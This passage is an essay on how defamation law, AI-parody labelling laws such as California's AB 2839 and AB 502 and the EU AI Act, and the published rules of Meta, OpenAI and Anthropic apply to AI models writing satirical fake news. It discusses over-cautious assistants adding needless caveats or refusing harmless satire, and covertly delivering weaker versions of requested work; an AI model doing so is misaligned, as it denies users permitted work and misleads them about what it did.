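The Supreme Court introduced the actual malice rule in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) to protect people who make honest mistakes when they criticise public officials. It later extended the rule to other public figures. Despite its name, the rule depends on whether speakers believe what they say, not on whether they feel spite. A reporter who hates a senator is protected if she believes her story is true, but not if she knows it is false.

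The actual malice rule fits satire badly because satirists always know they have made things up. Whitten and Isaacks argued that every satirist therefore acts with actual malice. On that reading, a rule meant to protect free debate would deny satirists the protection it gives reporters who make mistakes. Jefferson pointed out that *Hustler* would have lost if the Supreme Court had applied the rule that literally, since its editors knew Falwell had never given the interview.

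For satire, the Texas court therefore asked instead whether the publisher knew, or recklessly disregarded, that readers could reasonably interpret the article as stating actual facts. The *Observer*'s staff had good evidence that they had done neither. The writer and an editor had discussed fooling readers with a prank, but chose to let them in on the joke. They made the girl six because the authorities can't detain a child that young. After publication, the editor-in-chief answered readers who asked whether the story was real, and the next issue explained the joke. The staff admitted that they meant to ridicule the officials, but Jefferson held that this had no bearing on actual malice.

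The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported that the US Supreme Court declined to review the case and expressed no view on its merits, so the Texas version of the rule is binding only in Texas. Justice White offered a simpler answer in *Hustler*, writing that actual malice had little to do with a parody that contained no assertion of fact. But the Texas version is useful when a text could be read as fact or as parody, because under it, what the writer intended readers to believe matters.

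Those plans would be easy to discover if an assistant helped write the story. A user who asks for a story the other side will fall for has put the intention to deceive in writing. If the assistant suggests an impossible detail and the user keeps it, the conversation is evidence that the user wanted readers to see the joke. Leonard Lewin and his publisher spent five years keeping readers unsure about *Report from Iron Mountain*, so they would have found it much harder than the *Observer*'s staff to give such evidence.

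### Private people and governments

Writers have less protection when their target is a private person, who in most American states only has to prove negligence. For satire, that presumably means showing that a careful writer would have realised people might believe the story. Readers also know much less about private people. The *Esquire* post seemed absurd to readers who knew Farah's opinions, but most readers of a mock news report about somebody's neighbour don't know what the neighbour would do. So an assistant should be more careful with a named neighbour than with a president, even if the plot is the same.

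Governments have the least protection from satire. Chicago sued the *Chicago Tribune* over reports that the city was insolvent, and in 1923 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a city can't sue for libel. In *Sullivan*, the US Supreme Court treated libel on government as having no place in American law. The official who sued in that case oversaw the police in Montgomery, Alabama, and the advertisement he sued over criticised them without naming him. The Court refused to let him treat that criticism as an accusation against himself. In England, the House of Lords held in 1993 that Derbyshire County Council couldn't sue a newspaper for libel, because voters must be free to criticise the bodies they elect.

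If a government could sue over damage to its reputation, it could use public money to punish its critics, and almost any effective criticism would give it grounds to sue. Individual officials can still sue over stories about themselves, as Whitten and Isaacks did. Some countries also have laws against insulting their rulers, which work differently from defamation law.

### England and the European Court of Human Rights

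English law has no actual malice rule, and a defendant who claims a defamatory statement is true must prove it. Satirists there depend more on what a court decides their words mean.

In 2008 the *Guardian* published a mock diary in the voice of Elton John about the lavish annual ball he held for his AIDS foundation. The fictional John said the charity received whatever was left after the party's costs. The real John sued, arguing that readers would think little of the money went to charity. Mr Justice Tugendhat rejected the claim before trial. He reasoned that if the newspaper had discovered something so serious, it would have reported it as news, without jokes, so reasonable readers of a humorous column would not take the diary literally.

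This argument works only because the diary appeared in a humorous column. An assistant's text has no such setting until somebody publishes it, and the same words might look like an exposé on a page of local news.

Like Texas courts, English courts assume that people read past the headline, though Christopher Blair's readers usually did not. In *Charleston v. News Group* (1995), two actors from the soap opera *Neighbours* sued a newspaper that had printed pictures of their faces on the bodies of people having sex. The article explained that the pictures came from a computer game made without the actors' permission. The House of Lords accepted that some readers look only at headlines and pictures, but held that the actors could not base a claim on what those readers thought.

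Since the Defamation Act 2013, claimants in England and Wales have also had to show that a statement caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. An article on the media-law site Inforrm (2026) suggests that somebody defamed by an AI model would struggle to show this if only one person saw the text and didn't believe it. Most satire an assistant writes fits that description, at least until the user shares it.

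The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against states that have signed the European Convention. In 2007 it ruled against Austria for banning the exhibition of a painting that showed a politician and other public figures in sexual positions. The judges said that satire "naturally aims to provoke and agitate" and that courts must therefore examine any interference with it carefully.

In another case that year, Austrian courts had convicted a journalist of defamation over a satirical article about the skier Hermann Maier, who had broken his leg. The article imagined a rival celebrating and hoping Maier would break his other leg. The Austrian courts thought an average reader might miss the joke. The European judges disagreed and found that the conviction violated the journalist's freedom of expression. But their approach is less predictable than the American one, because they weigh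 free expression against the target's reputation and other interests in each case.

### Walters v. OpenAI

*Esquire* and the *Observer* chose what to publish, but an AI company usually doesn't know what its assistant has written until somebody complains. The first major American ruling on whether an AI company is liable for defamation came in May 2025 and concerned a mistake rather than satire.

Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link to the full complaint, it first replied that it couldn't read documents on the internet. After further attempts, it produced a summary in which the group accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. The real lawsuit contained no such accusation. Riehl was suspicious and found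 within ninety minutes that the summary was false, but Walters still sued OpenAI.

Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* reports that the Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds. On the first, the reasonable-reader test, the court held that a reasonable user in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact without checking it. Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented things and had seen several warnings about it, and the lawsuit he asked about was newer than the model's information.

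Second, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. He argued that the company was negligent to release a model it knew would make mistakes. The court replied that this rule would make developers liable for every error, however careful they were. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice, and nobody at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. Third, he admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

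Walters compared OpenAI to a "neighborhood gossip" who spreads a rumour while saying it might not be true, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025). The law professor Eugene Volokh makes a similar argument about AI models in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Communications Can Be Defamatory Even If Readers Realize There's a Considerable Risk*. He notes that people who pass on rumours have always been liable for them, even when they say they don't believe them. He adds that as models become more accurate, users have more reason to trust their wrong answers.

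Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute seems to have changed his emphasis. Before the ruling, he worried in *Suing OpenAI for ChatGPT-Produced Defamation* (2025) that warnings could make such suits impossible to win and leave companies with less reason to improve their models. After it, he argued in *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) that the decision encourages companies to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to check what a chatbot tells them.

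Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* reports that a friend-of-the-court brief opposed immunity for AI companies, but expressed doubt that knowing about errors in general should be enough to make them liable. The brief suggested asking whether Walters could identify a design decision that would have prevented the false answer.

Volokh is right that a general warning shouldn't settle these cases, since participants in the chatbot experiment changed their minds despite having read one. The *Walters* ruling is better support for a satire notice than for the standard reminder to check important information. But as Goldman points out, the case settles little because its facts were so favourable to OpenAI.

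### The suits since Walters

The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in 2025 because its chatbot had falsely connected him with the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. He later dropped that case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In October 2025 he sued Google over 22 statements by its AI models, including claims that he had sexually assaulted several women and shot a man in the leg. According to Brittain's *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (2025), Google replied that he had deliberately misused its tools to produce these statements and could not name anyone they had misled.

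On July 24, 2026, a Delaware judge allowed *Starbuck v. Google LLC* to continue (Adams, 2026). At this stage, a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's factual claims and decides only whether he could possibly win, so the ruling did not determine whether Google had defamed anyone. Judge Adams accepted, for the moment, Starbuck's claim that Google's AI had admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users.

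Google relied on *Walters*, but Adams noted that the Georgia court had ruled only after both sides had gathered evidence. She had no evidence yet of which warnings Google's users saw. Delaware law also doesn't require Starbuck to show that anyone believed the statements.

The most important difference is that Starbuck says he warned Google. He sent its legal department letters on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and the first of the 22 statements dates from August 14. Adams did not know exactly what the letters said. To prove actual malice, Starbuck will have to show that the people responsible for the AI's answers knew about the falsehoods or recklessly ignored them. Before *Walters*, Calvert had identified the same possible exception for cases where a company's staff already knew about a specific falsehood and did nothing.

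A Munich court has gone further, treating Google's AI Overviews as the company's own words and holding Google liable for false claims in them, according to *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google has contested the decision.

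None of these plaintiffs sued over a story that a user had asked an AI model to invent. Starbuck's case comes closest, because Google claims that he provoked the answers, but he says that other people were given them as fact.

### Who answers for a story the assistant wrote

Suppose the user who wants the tap-water report also asks the assistant to name the real head of Bergen's waterworks as the person who hid the tests. If American law applied and only the user saw the story, the official would have a weak defamation claim. The user knows the story is invented because he asked for it, so he has no reason to think less of her.

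A user who posts the story becomes its publisher, and an assistant's help in writing it is no defence. A judge would look at the whole post, including the site it appears on and any notice that it is satire. A flat agency report that accuses a named official of endangering a city could well fail the reasonable-reader test, even with "satire" at the top. The story would be safer if it accused her of something impossible, such as hiding the results inside a fjord and then inflating the fjord.

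Somebody else may then copy two paragraphs into a neighbourhood group without the title. A court would treat the copy as a new publication and judge it without the original's context. If the copier knew the story was invented, the official could probably prove actual malice. If the copier believed it, the official would have a much harder case, assuming the court treated her as a public official. American law also generally protects internet users who only repost what others have written. The official might therefore be unable to hold either the satirist or a copier who believed the story liable, even though her neighbours now think she poisoned them.

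Those neighbours can't sue for defamation either, because the claim belongs only to the person whose reputation suffered.

Courts have not settled what the company owes her. Inforrm's article calls who publishes an AI-generated statement one of the hardest questions in this area. Google accepted for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams didn't have to decide that point. Section 230, the US law that usually protects websites from liability for their users' posts, does not protect AI-generated content, according to the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with Volokh. The company could still argue that it gave fiction to a user who had asked for it, and that the user decided to present it as news. That argument would be weaker if the user had told the assistant that he meant to deceive people, or if the official had already complained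 about the story and the assistant kept writing it.

### What is lawful and still does harm

The original tap-water report, which doesn't name the official, would probably not be defamatory under American or English law. It accuses a government, which can't sue, and no individual has a good claim unless readers can tell who the official is. Adding her name would create most of the legal risk, but it would make little difference to the families who stopped drinking the water. An assistant that checked only for defamation might remove the name without addressing the harm to those families.

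Defamation law also does little about the *Protocols*, because the forger accused an entire people and American courts don't usually let members of so large a group sue over an accusation against all of them. Other laws, including new ones that require labels on certain AI-made parodies, cover some of what defamation law leaves out, but a story can comply with all of them and still do harm.

Courts have good reasons for leaving these gaps and protecting some stories that mislead people, because a ruling against a satirist can cost the writer a lot of money and frighten many others. An assistant can reasonably worry about readers whom a court would ignore, because it can do something much milder, such as making the ministry blame the fish or asking where the user plans to post the story.

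Jefferson knew such readers exist. He mentions in a footnote that a Michigan sheriff's department issued an urgent warning about al-Qaeda telemarketers after *The Onion* invented them. The department's mistake made no difference to the legal test, but the same department might well warn the whole county not to drink the water if it saw a made-up story about contamination.

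## Laws that require labels on AI-made parody: Kohls v. Bonta and the EU AI Act

Some legislatures have required labels on AI-made media that could pass for real. The labels are meant to warn audiences in advance, whereas a defamation suit comes after the damage. California passed two laws on such media in 2024, and a satirist's lawyers sued minutes after the governor signed them. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) gives the lawyers' account.

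### The Harris parody

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY" on X and YouTube. In it, an AI imitation of Harris's voice says she is "the ultimate diversity hire" and has spent four years learning from "the ultimate deep state puppet". Elon Musk, who owns X, shared the video that day without mentioning parody, and his post drew over 100 million views. Two days later, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that manipulating a voice in an ad like this one "should be illegal". The US District Court for the Eastern District of California recounts these events at the start of its *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), the first ruling in the case.

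Newsom signed both bills on September 17. The Babylon Bee, X and the video site Rumble later brought their own challenges.

### What the two laws asked of parody

AB 2655 applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. In the 120 days before an election, a platform had 72 hours to remove a convincing fake that was likely to harm a candidate once somebody complained about it. Satire and parody were exempt, but the law defined neither. Rumble receives about 12,000 hours of new video a day and relies on human reviewers. A site like that had good reason to delete a borderline parody, because candidates could sue over a video it left up, and the law set no penalty for removing too much.

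AB 2839 applied to people who posted or reposted the fakes. It covered "materially deceptive" audio or visual media, meaning digitally created or altered media that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. In the 120 days before an election, it barred anyone from knowingly distributing such media of a candidate if it was likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral chances.

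Parody was exempt from the ban only if it carried the sentence "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, *§ 20012* (2024), shows that the label had to stay on screen for the whole video, in text at least as large as the largest other text in the video. A label that size would have covered the entire frame of Kohls's parody.

Anyone who saw an unlabelled fake could sue for damages. The law required "malice", but it meant actual malice, which includes knowing that the content is false. That standard suits satirists poorly, as it does in defamation law, because they know their stories are made up.

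### The state's case

Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, automated phone calls used an imitation of President Biden's voice to urge voters not to vote. California cited those calls as proof that AI fakes had already deceived people. Its expert added that such fakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for a government to correct. Judge John Mendez agreed that the state had a compelling interest in protecting its elections.

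The satirists' expert replied that fact-checking tools such as X's Community Notes could serve the same purpose without restricting speech. Research on Community Notes better supports the state's position, because the notes tend to appear after most of the sharing has happened.

The state also argued that it wasn't silencing satirists, since they could post whatever they liked if they labeled it. Common Cause, a campaign group that defended AB 2839, pointed out that the law required a label only on parody realistic enough to fool a reasonable person. After Mendez ruled against AB 2655 in 2025, Newsom's spokesperson said the governor's office still believed in "commonsense labeling requirements", according to The Washington Stand.

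This defence would have been reasonable if the label had been small. But California struggled to say which parodies needed one. In 2024 it told the court that a voter could have believed the Harris video was real. At a hearing in August 2025, its lawyer took no position on whether AB 2839 covered that video, even though the video had started the dispute.

### What the court decided

On October 2, 2024, Mendez blocked nearly all of AB 2839 while the case continued, calling most of it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He reasoned that candidates could already sue for defamation or invasion of privacy, and that a label that fills the screen drowns out the parody. But he thought a more carefully designed label might be constitutional. He left in force a rule requiring audio to carry a spoken disclaimer at the beginning, at the end, and at least every two minutes in between.

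The final rulings, in August 2025, struck down the two laws for different reasons. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) rests entirely on Section 230, which protects websites from liability for users' posts. Mendez didn't decide whether AB 2655 violated freedom of speech, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a state can make anyone label a parody.

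In the *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), California also agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against other platforms, such as Facebook and YouTube. The agreement ends if an appeals court throws out the judgment.

The ruling on AB 2839 does deal with free speech. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Mendez found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that flattered one. The law also let almost anyone sue, whether or not the video had harmed them. He wrote that California could have tried a narrower law, such as a ban on false statements about when and where to vote.

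He also found the law too vague. An AI-made video of a candidate calling for open borders may please her supporters and repel everyone else, so nobody can know beforehand whether it is "likely to harm" her chances of winning.

Mendez was harsher about labels than he had been a year earlier, writing that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke". The state asked him to keep the label and strike out only the rule on its size. He refused because, without the ban, satirists would have to label their videos while people trying to deceive voters would not. He also withdrew his earlier approval of the audio rule.

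Mendez was right about a label that hides the whole picture, but his sentence goes too far as a claim about every label. Kohls had put "PARODY" in his title, and the video has done well on YouTube, where it is still marked as parody and as "altered or synthetic content", according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. Kohls chose that word and where to put it, though, and American courts care a great deal about whether a speaker chose a label or the law required it.

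### The appeal and the new California law

California appealed on September 19, 2025, and filed its opening brief in January 2026. It argues that Section 230 does not stop states from requiring platforms to take down certain material, according to MediaPost's *California To Court*. Kohls, Rumble and the Babylon Bee replied in March that the state had never proved that the content it targets "has ever deceived a single voter". Mendez had accepted that the calls in New Hampshire deceived people, but those calls were not jokes. The satirists have a point that there is little evidence about parody.

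The appeal concerns AB 2655. California dealt with AB 2839 by rewriting it. Newsom signed the new version, AB 502, on September 19, 2026, and it took effect at once so that it would cover the election on November 3. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 502* (2026) answers many of Mendez's objections:

| | AB 2839 (2024) | AB 502 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parody of a candidate | Allowed only with a label | Allowed if a reasonable person would understand it as satire or parody, or if it has a label |
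| Size of the label on a video | At least as large as the largest other text | At least 4% of the picture's height or width, whichever is less |
| Period for fakes of candidates | 120 days before an election | 30 days before an election |
| Which fakes of candidates | Those likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances | Those that would matter to voters' decisions or to confidence in the election |
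| Who can sue for damages | Anyone who saw it, among others | The person shown, candidates and committees in the election, and election officials |

In a standard high-definition video, 4% of the height is about 43 of 1,080 pixels, roughly the size of a subtitle. The new exemption also suits parodies like Kohls's. An AI voice may sound exactly like Harris, but a reasonable person who hears it boast of her incompetence should realise she didn't record it.

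AB 502 may still fail in court. It restricts election speech based on its content, and Mendez would probably find "material to a voter's electoral decisions" about as vague as the phrase it replaced. His injunction protects only the people and companies that sued over AB 2839, and whether it covers the rewritten version is unclear.

AB 502 also forbids people to remove the labels that candidates put on fakes of themselves, or to knowingly repost the fakes without those labels. This seems to be a response to copying without context, but a court might not extend it to a satirist's label.

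### Minnesota and Hawaii

On September 27, 2024, Kohls and Mary Franson, a Minnesota legislator, challenged Minnesota's ban on deepfakes of candidates. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to block it. She reasoned that the ban did not threaten Kohls, because he labelled his videos as parody, and that Franson had waited too long to sue. She did not decide whether the ban was constitutional. In Hawaii, the Babylon Bee challenged a law against deceptive election media and won in federal court on January 30, 2026.

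These results can be reconciled. The Minnesota judge read the ban as not covering labelled parody, so a satirist who had already used a label had little reason to object, whereas the California satirists objected to having to label their work.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union also requires labels, but its rules apply year-round and to any subject. Article 50(4) of the AI Act has separate rules for deepfakes and for text. A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, sound recording or video that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Anyone who uses an AI system to make one must disclose that it is artificial.

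The duty is lighter if the deepfake is part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work. The maker must still disclose that the work contains AI-generated material, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. For a comic film, a line in the opening credits might be enough. California's first law required its largest label from satirists, while the EU requires less of them than of other deepfake makers. But AB 502 now requires no label on satire that a reasonable person would recognise, so it is more lenient than the EU in that respect.

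The lighter duty applies only if the work is "evidently" satirical. If viewers could easily miss the joke, a satirist can't count on that exception and should label the deepfake as plainly as anyone else.

The labelling duty covers text only if someone publishes it "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". Even then, the publisher needs no label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper can therefore print an AI-written report on water quality without a label if an editor has reviewed the report and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility for it.

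Both duties fall on deployers, the Act's term for people and organisations that use an AI system, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Somebody who makes a joke for his friends isn't a deployer. Article 50(2) separately requires the makers of AI systems to mark what their systems generate, including text, so that software can detect that it is artificial. The mark doesn't have to be visible to readers.

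These rules began to apply on August 2, 2026. An amendment in July postponed other parts of the Act and gave the makers of systems already on the market a few extra months to add the hidden marks, but it didn't delay the duties in Article 50(4). The European Commission organised a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply. Its first draft, from December 2025, proposed a common icon for labelling deepfakes. The code can't create a duty to label text that the Act leaves out.

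### One written story under both laws

Both laws could apply to a version of the tap-water story set in Sacramento instead of Bergen. In it, a mayor who faces an election in three weeks has hidden two years of test results showing contamination. A user asks an assistant to write the story in 300 words, in the flat style of a news agency, then posts it on a satirical website that he runs as a business in Copenhagen.

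California's law doesn't cover the story. The findings at the start of AB 502 mention fake "text content", but the ban applies only to audio and visual media. The user doesn't have to label the story, no matter how believable it is or how close the election is. The assistant's maker has no duty either, since the law is aimed at people who distribute fakes to the public, and the maker only gave a draft to one user.

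Under the EU's rules, the AI's maker must add a hidden mark to the text, and there is no exception for satire. The user probably doesn't have to add a visible label. The deepfake rule doesn't cover text, and the rule for text applies only when it is published to inform the public. He is publishing the story to mock the mayor, not to inform anyone about the water. If a regulator disagreed about his purpose, he could answer that he had reviewed the story and takes responsibility for it.

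Suppose a reader then pastes two paragraphs into a neighbourhood group in Sacramento without naming the site. The reader didn't use the AI system and isn't acting professionally, so Article 50(4) doesn't apply to her. Her neighbours can't see the hidden mark, even if it survives the pasting, and neither law requires anyone to warn them.

Readers would not learn from a visible AI label that the tests are invented. An assistant can say so above the title, even if no law requires it.

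If the user instead asks for the mayor's confession as a recording in the mayor's own voice, California would require a spoken disclaimer unless a reasonable person would recognise the satire. The EU would require the user to disclose that the voice is artificial even if everyone recognised the satire. An assistant that can make such a recording should tell the user about these requirements before he posts it.

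## What companies tell their assistants: Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic

The law leaves decisions about most written satire to the people who write and publish it, so an assistant's answer to the Bergen request depends largely on its maker's rules. Three companies' rules are public in some detail. Meta's were in an internal document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which Reuters reported on in August 2025. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave and includes sample requests and replies. Anthropic published a new constitution for its assistant, Claude, in January 2026 and uses it in training. OpenAI and Anthropic also have usage policies, which apply to customers rather than the model.

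OpenAI revises its Model Spec often. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the latest version, which is organised around five values, including honesty and minimising harm. OpenAI also changed some default behaviours, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new and old texts and found them "philosophically and practically similar". The version of October 27, 2025, which has several examples that bear directly on satire, is therefore still a fair guide, though OpenAI may have changed some details since.

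### Whether a disclaimer is enough

A Meta rules document allowed the company's assistant to create false content as long as it explicitly acknowledged that the content was untrue. *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, a Reuters report carried by Dawn, gives the document's example of an article alleging that a living British royal has chlamydia. According to Global News, the document called this claim "verifiably false". The assistant could still write the article if it added a disclaimer.

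This rule doesn't require the article about the royal to be funny or to criticise anything the royal has done, and the tap-water report would also pass with one added line. Taken literally, the rule would require that line on the story about inflatable fjords too, which hardly anyone would believe even without it.

A disclaimer has some value, as the Ohio State researchers found when they tested humour labels. But nothing else in the article about the royal shows that it is invented, so a screenshot that cropped out the disclaimer would pass for news, and a court might well find even the full article defamatory.

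After Reuters asked about the document, Meta removed passages that had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. It called those passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", according to PC Gamer, but had no comment on the royal example. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters had flagged, so the disclaimer rule seems to have stayed in place, at least at first. Meta declined to share the updated document, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports.

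Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School, who studies how technology companies regulate speech, was puzzled that Meta would let its assistant write some of the material in the document. In Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), she distinguishes between a platform that allows a user to post troubling content and one that produces the content itself. Her example was a passage on race and intelligence, but the distinction applies equally well to the article about the royal. If a user posted that article on Facebook, Meta would have to decide whether to remove something a person had written, whereas its assistant can decline to write the article without removing anyone's words.

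The user is partly the author of what an assistant writes, because the assistant writes only what the user requests. This is why an assistant can write a murderer's confession for a novelist. Douek's distinction is still a good reason to expect more of an assistant than of a platform, but it doesn't establish how much more.

One example in OpenAI's Spec seems to directly contradict Meta's rule. A user asks for a pamphlet to convince young people to join ISIS. In the reply that OpenAI (2025) marks as a violation, the assistant describes the group's killings, says it doesn't endorse such views and then writes the pamphlet. OpenAI comments, "Content is disallowed, even with a disclaimer". In the approved reply, the assistant declines, then explains how such pamphlets work and how to recognise when someone is being radicalised.

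The two companies disagree less than this suggests. A recruitment pamphlet attracts young people by offering them purpose and belonging, and a line of disapproval does little to counter that. A notice on a false report about a royal at least contradicts the claim that readers might otherwise believe. The Spec has no example of a user requesting a false medical claim about a real person. Still, OpenAI's order of reasoning also applies to satire. An assistant should first decide whether the text is acceptable, and only then whether a label would improve it.

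Anthropic's constitution has no rule that a disclaimer makes harmful content acceptable. It lists needless caveats among the faults of an over-cautious assistant, and OpenAI also discourages excessive disclaimers. A one-line satire notice is easy to defend under either company's guidance because it may help later readers, but a paragraph about the dangers of misinformation attached to a joke about fjords would be harder to defend.

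### Is it lying to invent the facts?

In the Spec's most relevant example, a user writing a satirical news article about the economy asks for made-up government statistics. In the approved reply, the assistant writes that, according to the Ministry of Finance, unemployment fell to 2.3% last quarter and inflation dropped by 50%, then offers to invent more. OpenAI says this isn't lying, because the user has no reasonable expectation of truth.

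That is right about the user. But the same section also tells the assistant not to mislead third parties by default, and the explanation doesn't mention the article's readers. The invented figures are plausible rather than funny. Some countries have had unemployment that low, and inflation halves whenever it falls from 4% to 2%. Anyone who copied the sentence would have believable false news attributed to an official source.

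The harm here would be small, since readers can easily look up the real unemployment rate. But the same explanation would also apply to invented laboratory results for Bergen's water. An assistant could make the satire better and the figures safer by reporting that unemployment had fallen to minus 4% after the ministry began counting dogs.

Mowshowitz complains that many examples in the new Spec have obvious answers, so a model can't learn from them how to handle difficult cases. The older example about statistics has a similar weakness, and would have been much more instructive if the user had asked for figures that could frighten people.

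Like OpenAI, Anthropic forbids even white lies, but its honesty rules cover only sincere assertions, so Claude isn't lying when it argues a side or plays a role that the user has set up. The same presumably applies to satire, so Claude could write the Bergen report without breaking those rules.

The constitution also asks Claude to behave like a conscientious professional, who doesn't harm or deceive third parties on a client's behalf. This is more useful for satire because it focuses on the story's readers. Two users might ask for the same three hundred words, one to make readers laugh at the ministry and the other to make them believe the story, but only the second is asking Claude to deceive anyone.

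### What to assume about the user

OpenAI tells its assistant to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and to refuse only when the rules require it. In one example, a user asks for help writing content that makes a competitor look bad. The assistant offers to write about the strengths of the user's own product. OpenAI marks a refusal to spread "negative or false information" as a violation, because the user never asked for anything false.

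OpenAI also says the assistant shouldn't decide whether to refuse by asking about the user's intentions. If someone asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, it should do the calculation without asking whether they plan to build the bomb. But if the person mentions wanting to buy enough explosives to fill it, the assistant should decline to do the same calculation. OpenAI reasons that helping someone who has declared a harmful purpose would implicitly endorse it.

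This affects how an assistant should ask the Bergen user where he plans to post the story. The question is useful if the answer will change the writing. A story for a well-known comedy site can rely partly on readers expecting jokes there, while one for a Facebook group needs a joke in the first sentence. The question works badly as a test of character, because a dishonest user will lie and an honest one may feel accused. So an assistant should generally ask only if it is willing to write some version of the story whatever the answer.

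OpenAI's position is less clear when a user openly says that he hopes the other side will believe his story. Its rule about declared purposes is in a section on "illicit" behaviour, and fooling strangers with an invented story is often legal. Anthropic says more directly that clear ill intent can be a reason for Claude to decline something it would otherwise do.

When a sender's intentions aren't clear, Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response to all of them. Claude should decline some requests even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, would misuse the answer. It can accept others even if most of the senders mean harm, because the possible harm is slight. The fjord story is the second kind of request, since even a thousand malicious people could do almost nothing with it.

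The tap-water report is harder. Most people who asked for it would probably be writing comedy or testing the assistant, but a few might post it and frighten a city. Anthropic tells Claude to consider how severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it would affect and how much Claude's help adds. A false alarm about water could affect many people, though mostly for only a day or two. Claude's help adds little, since the report is only two paragraphs of news prose, but two careful people could weigh these factors and still disagree about whether Claude should write it.

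The best answer is probably to write the report with the disloyal fish in it and tell the user about the change. Anthropic requires this openness because it considers secretly delivering a weaker version dishonest. An assistant that moved the story to "a small northern country" without telling the user would break this rule.

OpenAI has also moved away from flat refusals. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that it adopted "safe completion" as its style of refusing in September 2025. The assistant briefly explains why it can't do everything the user asked, then does as much as it safely can.

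### Jokes about real people

OpenAI tells its assistant not to gratuitously abuse individuals, but a user can override this rule with an explicit request. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a short, balding computer science professor asks the assistant to roast him, and it makes fun of his hairline. Refusing him would violate the Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users can override the rule against abuse because it is a default. Nobody can override the hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb.

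The professor is an easy case because he asked for jokes about himself. Neither a finance minister nor the user's neighbour has agreed to be mocked. The default on abuse doesn't distinguish between the two, although American defamation law does. OpenAI makes a similar distinction about personal information, letting its assistant give out a mayor's office number but not her mobile number. It would be sensible to extend that distinction to satire, so that an assistant can mock the minister's budget freely but takes more care with a story about a named neighbour's secret plot.

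One of OpenAI's hard rules prohibits hateful content about protected groups, such as a race or religion. This would stop an assistant from turning a satire like Joly's into something like the *Protocols*. Meta's document also banned hate speech in general, but Dawn reports that it made an exception for statements that demean people based on protected characteristics. Under this exception, Meta's assistant could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

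Anthropic's usage policy, as of September 2025, forbids customers to create misleading information about a person, group or organisation. It also forbids conspiratorial narratives meant to target one. Because a government is an organisation, the second ban, read literally, covers nearly every satirical conspiracy story, including the one about the fjords.

Anthropic can hardly have intended that, because its constitution treats creative expression as valuable and criticises assistants that refuse to engage with fiction. The ban is more sensibly read as applying only to stories meant to be believed, and Anthropic could make this clear by adding a sentence about satire.

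### Political persuasion and even-handedness

OpenAI also has a hard rule against creating content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group. The assistant should decline to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or posts that use economic worries to stir up anti-government feeling among young British adults. It can write political content for a broad audience about any politician or party.

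The rule therefore allows a satire of the Norwegian government for general readers, but not a version written to frighten new parents in Bergen before a council election. Because it depends on the audience rather than the truth, it would also stop an accurate leaflet that exploited those parents' fears. It can't replace a rule against disinformation, since it wouldn't stop a false report addressed to the whole city.

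OpenAI's usage policies also ban political campaigning, including producing political messages at scale. That might cover a request for ten versions of the story about Obama's royalties, though the policies leave it to the model to distinguish satire from campaigning.

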